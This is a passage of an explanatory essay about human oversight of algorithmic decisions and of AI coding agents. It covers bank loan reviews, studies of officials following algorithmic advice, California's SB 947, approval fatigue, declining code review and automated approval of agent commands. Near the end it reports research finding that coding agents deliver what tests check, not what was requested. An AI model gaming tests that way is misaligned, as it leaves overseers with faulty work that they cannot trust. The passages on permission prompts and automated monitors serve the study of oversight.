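He first argues from experiments and field studies that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations don't reliably help them tell the two apart. He then argues that a rule that doesn't work does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that official, much as the operators in Elish's examples were blamed.

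Green proposes moving the burden from the official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The demand for evidence would suit a bank as well as a government agency. The bank could test the program on old applications with planted errors before any real applicant depended on the officer to catch errors. Democratic approval is harder to apply to a bank, because customers don't elect its managers. A financial regulator might give approval instead, though it would have less of a claim to speak for the public.

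Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the AI Act doesn't rely on Article 14 alone. It also has requirements on data quality, accuracy, testing and record-keeping, and it treats the overseer as protection against the remaining risks. This partly answers the charge that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable, but only if regulators enforce the other requirements. If they don't, the overseer becomes the main safeguard, as Vasquez did in Uber's car.

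Others think oversight can work under the right conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the overseer needs enough power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, control over her own conduct, and suitable intentions. The first two conditions closely resemble those for moral responsibility, so an organisation that meets them makes it fairer to hold the overseer responsible, and also makes her more likely to catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also keep human oversight as a goal, but complain that current rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet their requirements.

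Green's evidence is also strongest against one kind of oversight, in which someone checks a long stream of decisions that are nearly all correct. But when the baker uses the right to contest a decision under Article 22, the reviewer gets a specific claim to investigate and evidence that the program never had, and is more likely to find the error than somebody checking every refusal. However, many people never complain, and those with the least time or confidence may be the least likely to.

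### How officials treat advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested how people in the Netherlands treat algorithmic advice in public decisions. In their first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it.

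The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a minority that faces negative stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. Human review might therefore make an algorithm's effects less fair, even if the algorithm treated everyone alike, because reviewers would correct its mistakes about some people more often than about others.

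But the participants in both experiments were ordinary citizens. When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no special deference to algorithms, but they did not find the selective pattern. The Dutch government had recently had a scandal in which tax officials, guided partly by a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but checking it would require similar data from before the scandal, and this alertness may fade.

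These results challenge Green less than they seem to, because they show that people didn't favour algorithms over human experts, while he is concerned with whether people catch an algorithm's errors. Someone who gives too much weight to every adviser would defer to algorithms no more than to human experts, but would still be a poor overseer.

In a study closer to the loan officer's job, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025). They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This supports Green, because protecting people from discrimination is one of the main reasons for having an overseer.

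Field evidence is more mixed. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied workers at an American child-welfare hotline who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. When a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores, the workers were less likely to follow those than the right ones, even though overriding the tool could require a supervisor's approval. They had an advantage over the professionals in the European study because they knew what the caller had alleged, which the score didn't take into account.

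Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk tool's recommendations in some cases but not in others. The recommendations didn't detectably improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, so it is unclear what the county gained from the tool. But the tool alone would generally have done worse than the judge, so keeping a human in charge was sensible there.

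Officials seem to do best when they have relevant information that the software lacks. An employee who sees only the score and the data behind it can contribute little, and she may introduce her own prejudices.

### Firing workers in California

In 2026, California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 because he thought its rules were too broad, Bloomberg Law reported in *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The new bill was awaiting his decision by early September 2026.

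SB 947 is narrower than the European laws, since it covers only discipline and dismissal, but it deals more directly with employers who add a token human reviewer. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), it has separate rules for employers who rely "primarily" on a system. In those cases a person would have to review the decision and corroborate it, and the worker could ask to see the data behind it. Corroborating means finding support other than the system's output. A manager who reads "low productivity" on a screen and agrees has reviewed the decision without corroborating it. To meet the bill's requirement, the manager would also have to look at the worker's actual output, and might then discover that she was on sick leave for half the month.

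In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether a review of this kind was real. Uber had cut off drivers for alleged fraud and said that its staff had examined their cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the staff's part was much more than symbolic.

### Telling a real review from a signature

The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest thing to measure. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but nobody can study a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Green made a similar point about human overseers in Hindi's *Green* (2025): "they have many cases to review". A very short time can show that a review was not real, but a long one proves little, because an employee can leave a file open without reading it.

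The override rate is more informative but easy to misread. Poland's job centres once used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide what help they could get. Clerks could change the result and did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That suggests rubber-stamping, but careful clerks would also have made few changes if the program was nearly always right.

A high override rate can be just as misleading. Suppose a bank's program refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. One reviewer overturns 50 refusals at random, and on average corrects two or three mistakes and approves about 47 people who should have been refused. Another reviewer reads the files and overturns 30 refusals, of which 25 were mistakes. The second reviewer is far better at the job but has an override rate of 3%, compared with 5% for the first.

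The bank can't easily use its own records to tell these reviewers apart, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. But it could mix in files with known errors, such as a bankruptcy that belongs to someone else, and count how many each reviewer catches. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones.

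Authority and access to evidence are easier to check in advance. An inspector can find out whether the reviewer needs permission to disagree, whether anyone has lost a bonus for disagreeing, and whether the reviewer can see the bank statements or only the score. If she can see only the score, giving her more time will not help her check it.

A bank could also test whether its reviewers rely on the score. It would show two groups of reviewers the same old applications with different scores. If most decisions change with the score, the reviewers are following it. The bank could then keep the score fixed and alter the file, for example by removing fifteen years of punctual repayments. If the decisions stay the same, the reviewers are ignoring the file. A court could use the results to judge whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score, which it can't judge from a 98% rate of agreement alone.

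## Approving the work of software agents

A software agent is a program that runs on a language model and takes actions as well as answering questions. It can open files, change them and run commands on a user's computer. A programmer working with an agent may approve dozens of steps in an afternoon, whereas an employee reviewing a loan refusal has one decision and one file to consider. Any of those steps can contain decisions the programmer never notices.

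### One working session

Suppose the bank asks a programmer to stop its program from confusing the baker with his bankrupt namesake. She describes the problem to an agent, which reads the code and proposes comparing dates of birth as well as names before linking a bankruptcy to a customer. That seems sensible, so she accepts the plan. The agent then edits several files, writes tests (short programs that check whether the code gives the expected results), runs them, corrects a mistake and runs them again.

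Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With that setting, a programmer might click "approve" thirty times. When all the tests pass, the agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the company's shared code. A colleague glances through it, approves it without comment and merges it into the program.

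But some old bankruptcy records have no date of birth, and the agent wrote a line that counts a missing date as a match. The plan didn't mention this case, and every test used a complete record. The namesake's record is one of the incomplete ones, so the program will refuse the baker again. The bank's managers should decide whether to presume that a customer is bankrupt when data are missing, but the two people who approved the agent's work didn't know that it had made this decision.

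The example is invented, but real programmers describe similar habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Most never deliberately watched an agent's reasoning while it worked. They gave it small tasks and checked the results, often treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done and passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A programmer relying on either shortcut would have missed the line about missing dates.

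Some developers were stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. But code is slow to read when someone else wrote it. Another developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Whenever an agent corrects a mistake, the developer may have to review everything again, because the agent may have changed other things too.

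### Twice as many changes

The best evidence on volume comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

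| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, though AI may not account for all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months. Other methods gave smaller and less certain gains.

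AI companies report similar shares of machine-written code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure is self-reported by a company that sells Claude, and it doesn't show how much of the code a person read.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. By a rough calculation from the percentages in the table, about 11 of every 100 pull requests initially had no human review. For every 100 it initially handled, the company later handled 310, of which about 99 had no human review, nine times as many. The number that received a written comment from a person also rose, from 39 to about 65. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many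 without comment. Some of these silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it is impossible to tell which from the records.

Code review has declined in other projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on pull requests that showed signs of AI use, and 46% as many on those that didn't. Because both rates fell, the decline doesn't seem limited to code that reviewers knew a machine had written. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributions from people with no established role in a project got less scrutiny than those from core members.

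The evidence is mixed on whether agents' pull requests are merged faster than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that open-source projects merged agents' pull requests faster, but at He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than human ones to go from first human review to merging. The difference may arise because open-source contributors give agents smaller and better-defined jobs.

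### What steady rates can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These figures are somewhat reassuring, because if developers had begun to merge code that plainly didn't work, they would have had to undo a lot more of it.

Merge and revert rates are weak evidence about the quality of review. A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate, even if many of the changes are faulty. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the change has been merged, but staff revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them with a serious fault, and its staff notice and revert 25. Later it merges 2,000 a month, of which 160 are faulty, and the staff revert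 50. The revert rate is 2.5% both times, but the number of faulty changes left in the code each month has risen from 25 to 110.

He and his colleagues looked for other signs of trouble. As developers used AI more, their bug fixes grew 2.6 times while their pull requests overall grew 1.8 times. The extra fixes might have been for old bugs or for new ones that AI had introduced, so the researchers checked what developers did in the week after merging a pull request. After an AI-written one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. But the researchers couldn't link a fix to the change that had made it necessary, and they acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects and code that will be hard to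 maintain.

The bank's faulty line would look fine on all these measures. The colleague merged it, and nobody will revert it until the baker complains.

### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is worse than a shortage of reviewers, because supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision needs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To oversee an agent, a person needs to pay attention, know what the agent is doing and why, and be skilled enough to judge it.
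2. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. This is approval fatigue.
3. People who only approve steps lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it means.
4. They also get less practice at the work itself, so their skill fades, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.
5. So "oversight degrades the overseer".

They add that the damage could reinforce itself. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

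The evidence for approval fatigue is the most direct, though it comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. The company tested how often people stopped a dangerous command when Claude Code asked for permission to run it. According to the software vendor Hyrax, they stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after people had answered 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

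Fatigue could explain the decline within a session. But people missed more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start, so most of the failure must have another cause. Perhaps they couldn't tell what the commands would do, or had learnt in earlier sessions that prompts are nearly always harmless.

Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Like a bank's 98% agreement with a score, this rate alone proves little, since most commands are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, which is more informative because it suggests that they do think about a decision when it seems to need thought.

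The evidence that developers lose situation awareness when they use software agents comes mostly from their own accounts, as in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The evidence that programmers permanently lose skills is even weaker. Margondai and colleagues found only industry usage data and self-reports, and they describe causal evidence as pending. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the brain recordings of essay writers, which can't establish lasting harm. They present the training loop as a possibility and report no case of it.

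A company needs to know whether its reviewers are tired or have lost their skill, because a tired reviewer can recover overnight, while lost skill requires retraining. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study may have needed neither rest nor retraining. They commented on as many pull requests as before, which seems more consistent with having too much to read than with having forgotten how to review.

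Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs someone to authorise its actions while it is working. The distinction is fair, but programmers may be adapting in another way, by checking the finished work instead of watching each step. Whether this is safe depends on how well they can check the work.

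### Learning a library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects people's ability to check code in a field that is new to them. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could use a GPT-4o chatbot that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone could read instructions and search the web. Afterwards, they all took a quiz without AI.

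The group with the chatbot scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, but it is closer to 15% of the available marks. The chatbot group was not detectably faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably the skill that matters most for supervising an agent. People without the chatbot had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with it, so they had more practice at fixing errors.

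Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the chatbot users and sorted nearly all of them by how they had worked:

| How they used the chatbot | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
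| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people with the best scores let the chatbot write the code, so people may not need to write every line themselves to understand it. Typing out the chatbot's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference. The groups that scored better all asked for explanations.

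But the top group had only two people and, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who kept asking the chatbot to fix their errors may have done badly because they were already struggling, so the random assignment supports the overall gap but not the ranking of the six methods.

The session lasted about an hour, and the researchers told everyone to finish the tasks as fast as they could, which does not encourage learning. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than the chatbot in their study, because agents leave people with less to do. That is plausible but untested, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats AI's effect on skills across whole populations as an open question.

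### Answering for work one hasn't read

A head of engineering might find these worries exaggerated. She has always been accountable for far more code than she could read, so she has relied on tests, read a sample, and trusted programmers with a good record. A manager who delegates to employees remains accountable for how she chose and supervised them, and the head of engineering could treat agents the same way.

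For much routine work she is right. If an agent writes code that resizes pictures on a website, mistakes are easy to see and undo. Somebody who knows what the code is for can write the tests before the agent starts. She can also use a random sample to estimate a likely upper limit on the rate of faults she is overlooking. If 1% of changes contain a serious fault, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen changes is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 300. So if she has 300 randomly chosen changes read carefully and nobody finds a serious fault, she has good reason to believe the rate is under 1%. A department of 100 developers, each producing 44 changes per month, produces about 4,400 a month, so the sample is about 7% of them.

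This is a respectable way to take responsibility, and better than clicking "approve" on all 4,400, but it depends on conditions that agents often fail to meet.

If the readers miss half the faults in the changes they read, she needs a sample of about 600. Sampling is also nearly useless against rare disasters. To rule out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 changes, she would need the readers to check about 30,000, so code that could erase every customer's records needs its own review, however good the average change is.

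An agent's track record is informative only if the model behind it stays the same. During He and colleagues' study, Anthropic released three major models in about six months. A manager who had spent half a year learning what to expect from one model might find that her developers had switched to another with different weaknesses.

Tests are a weaker safeguard when the agent can work towards them. *Building to the Test* (2026) argues that coding agents deliver what people check rather than what they requested. In its experiment, agents had to reproduce the behaviour of existing software. They could learn the names of the tests they failed but never saw the tests themselves. The researchers counted how many of 222 tests each result passed and audited the code separately, because a program can pass its tests without being what the client asked for.

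If the agent also writes the tests, they may miss the same cases as the code. The agent that overlooked missing dates of birth in the bank's code also overlooked them in its tests. An AI reviewer based on the same model might overlook them too. The practitioners quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) disagree about how good agents are at writing tests. One describes AI as generally bad at it but still helpful, while another says agents are great at it.

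An experienced employee might also have asked what to do about the missing dates. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said people can fill in unstated requirements sensibly, but agents often can't without detailed instructions. A manager who relies on her staff to raise such questions can't assume that an agent will.

Finally, an organization that reviews only some changes should do so by choice. At He and colleagues' company, the volume of changes outgrew what reviewers could handle, and the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval only late in the study. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which changes can go without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. A manager who has done this can explain why nobody read a particular change, rather than saying only that there was too much to read.

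### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies. An agent could ask the programmer to write down her own view before it shows its recommendation, or group related steps so that she can judge them together. Her employer could enforce breaks, rotate people between jobs, stop rewarding sheer output, and plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether she catches them. It could also track how long she spends on each review. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measurement.

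Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues leave testing them with agents to future work. They warn that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. They also recommend regular work without AI, which may be hard to enforce. In the first two trial runs of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, about 35% and 25% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. Nobody did in the next two, for which the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

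*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes checking whether people still understand the code. An auditor might pick a merged change at random and ask whoever approved it to explain what it does. The bank's programmer could describe the plan, but a question about incomplete records would probably have exposed the fault. She would have been in the same position as the students who couldn't quote their own essays, except that she could still have corrected the code before it harmed anyone.

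Another approach is to interrupt people less often. *Hedwig* (2026) proposes a tool that adjusts how much an agent may do without asking. A survey of 21 experienced users guided its design. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code, and 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones.

Anthropic has gone further and handed most approvals to a program. In August 2026, it made automated approval the default on most of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). One member of the Claude Code team told Willison, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow." By the company's figures, automated approval would cut the share of dangerous commands that get through from 86% to 11%. If those figures hold up, people should not be the ones approving commands.

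But a program that blocks dangerous commands wouldn't stop the bank's faulty line, because the command that saves it to a file is safe. With automated approval, the programmer sees the plan beforehand and the finished code afterwards, and the agent may work all night in between. One user quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. He could spend the time he saved reading them closely. But Anthropic also reports that business customers who use automated approval produce about 25% more pull requests, so some of the saved time probably goes into producing more code for somebody to review.
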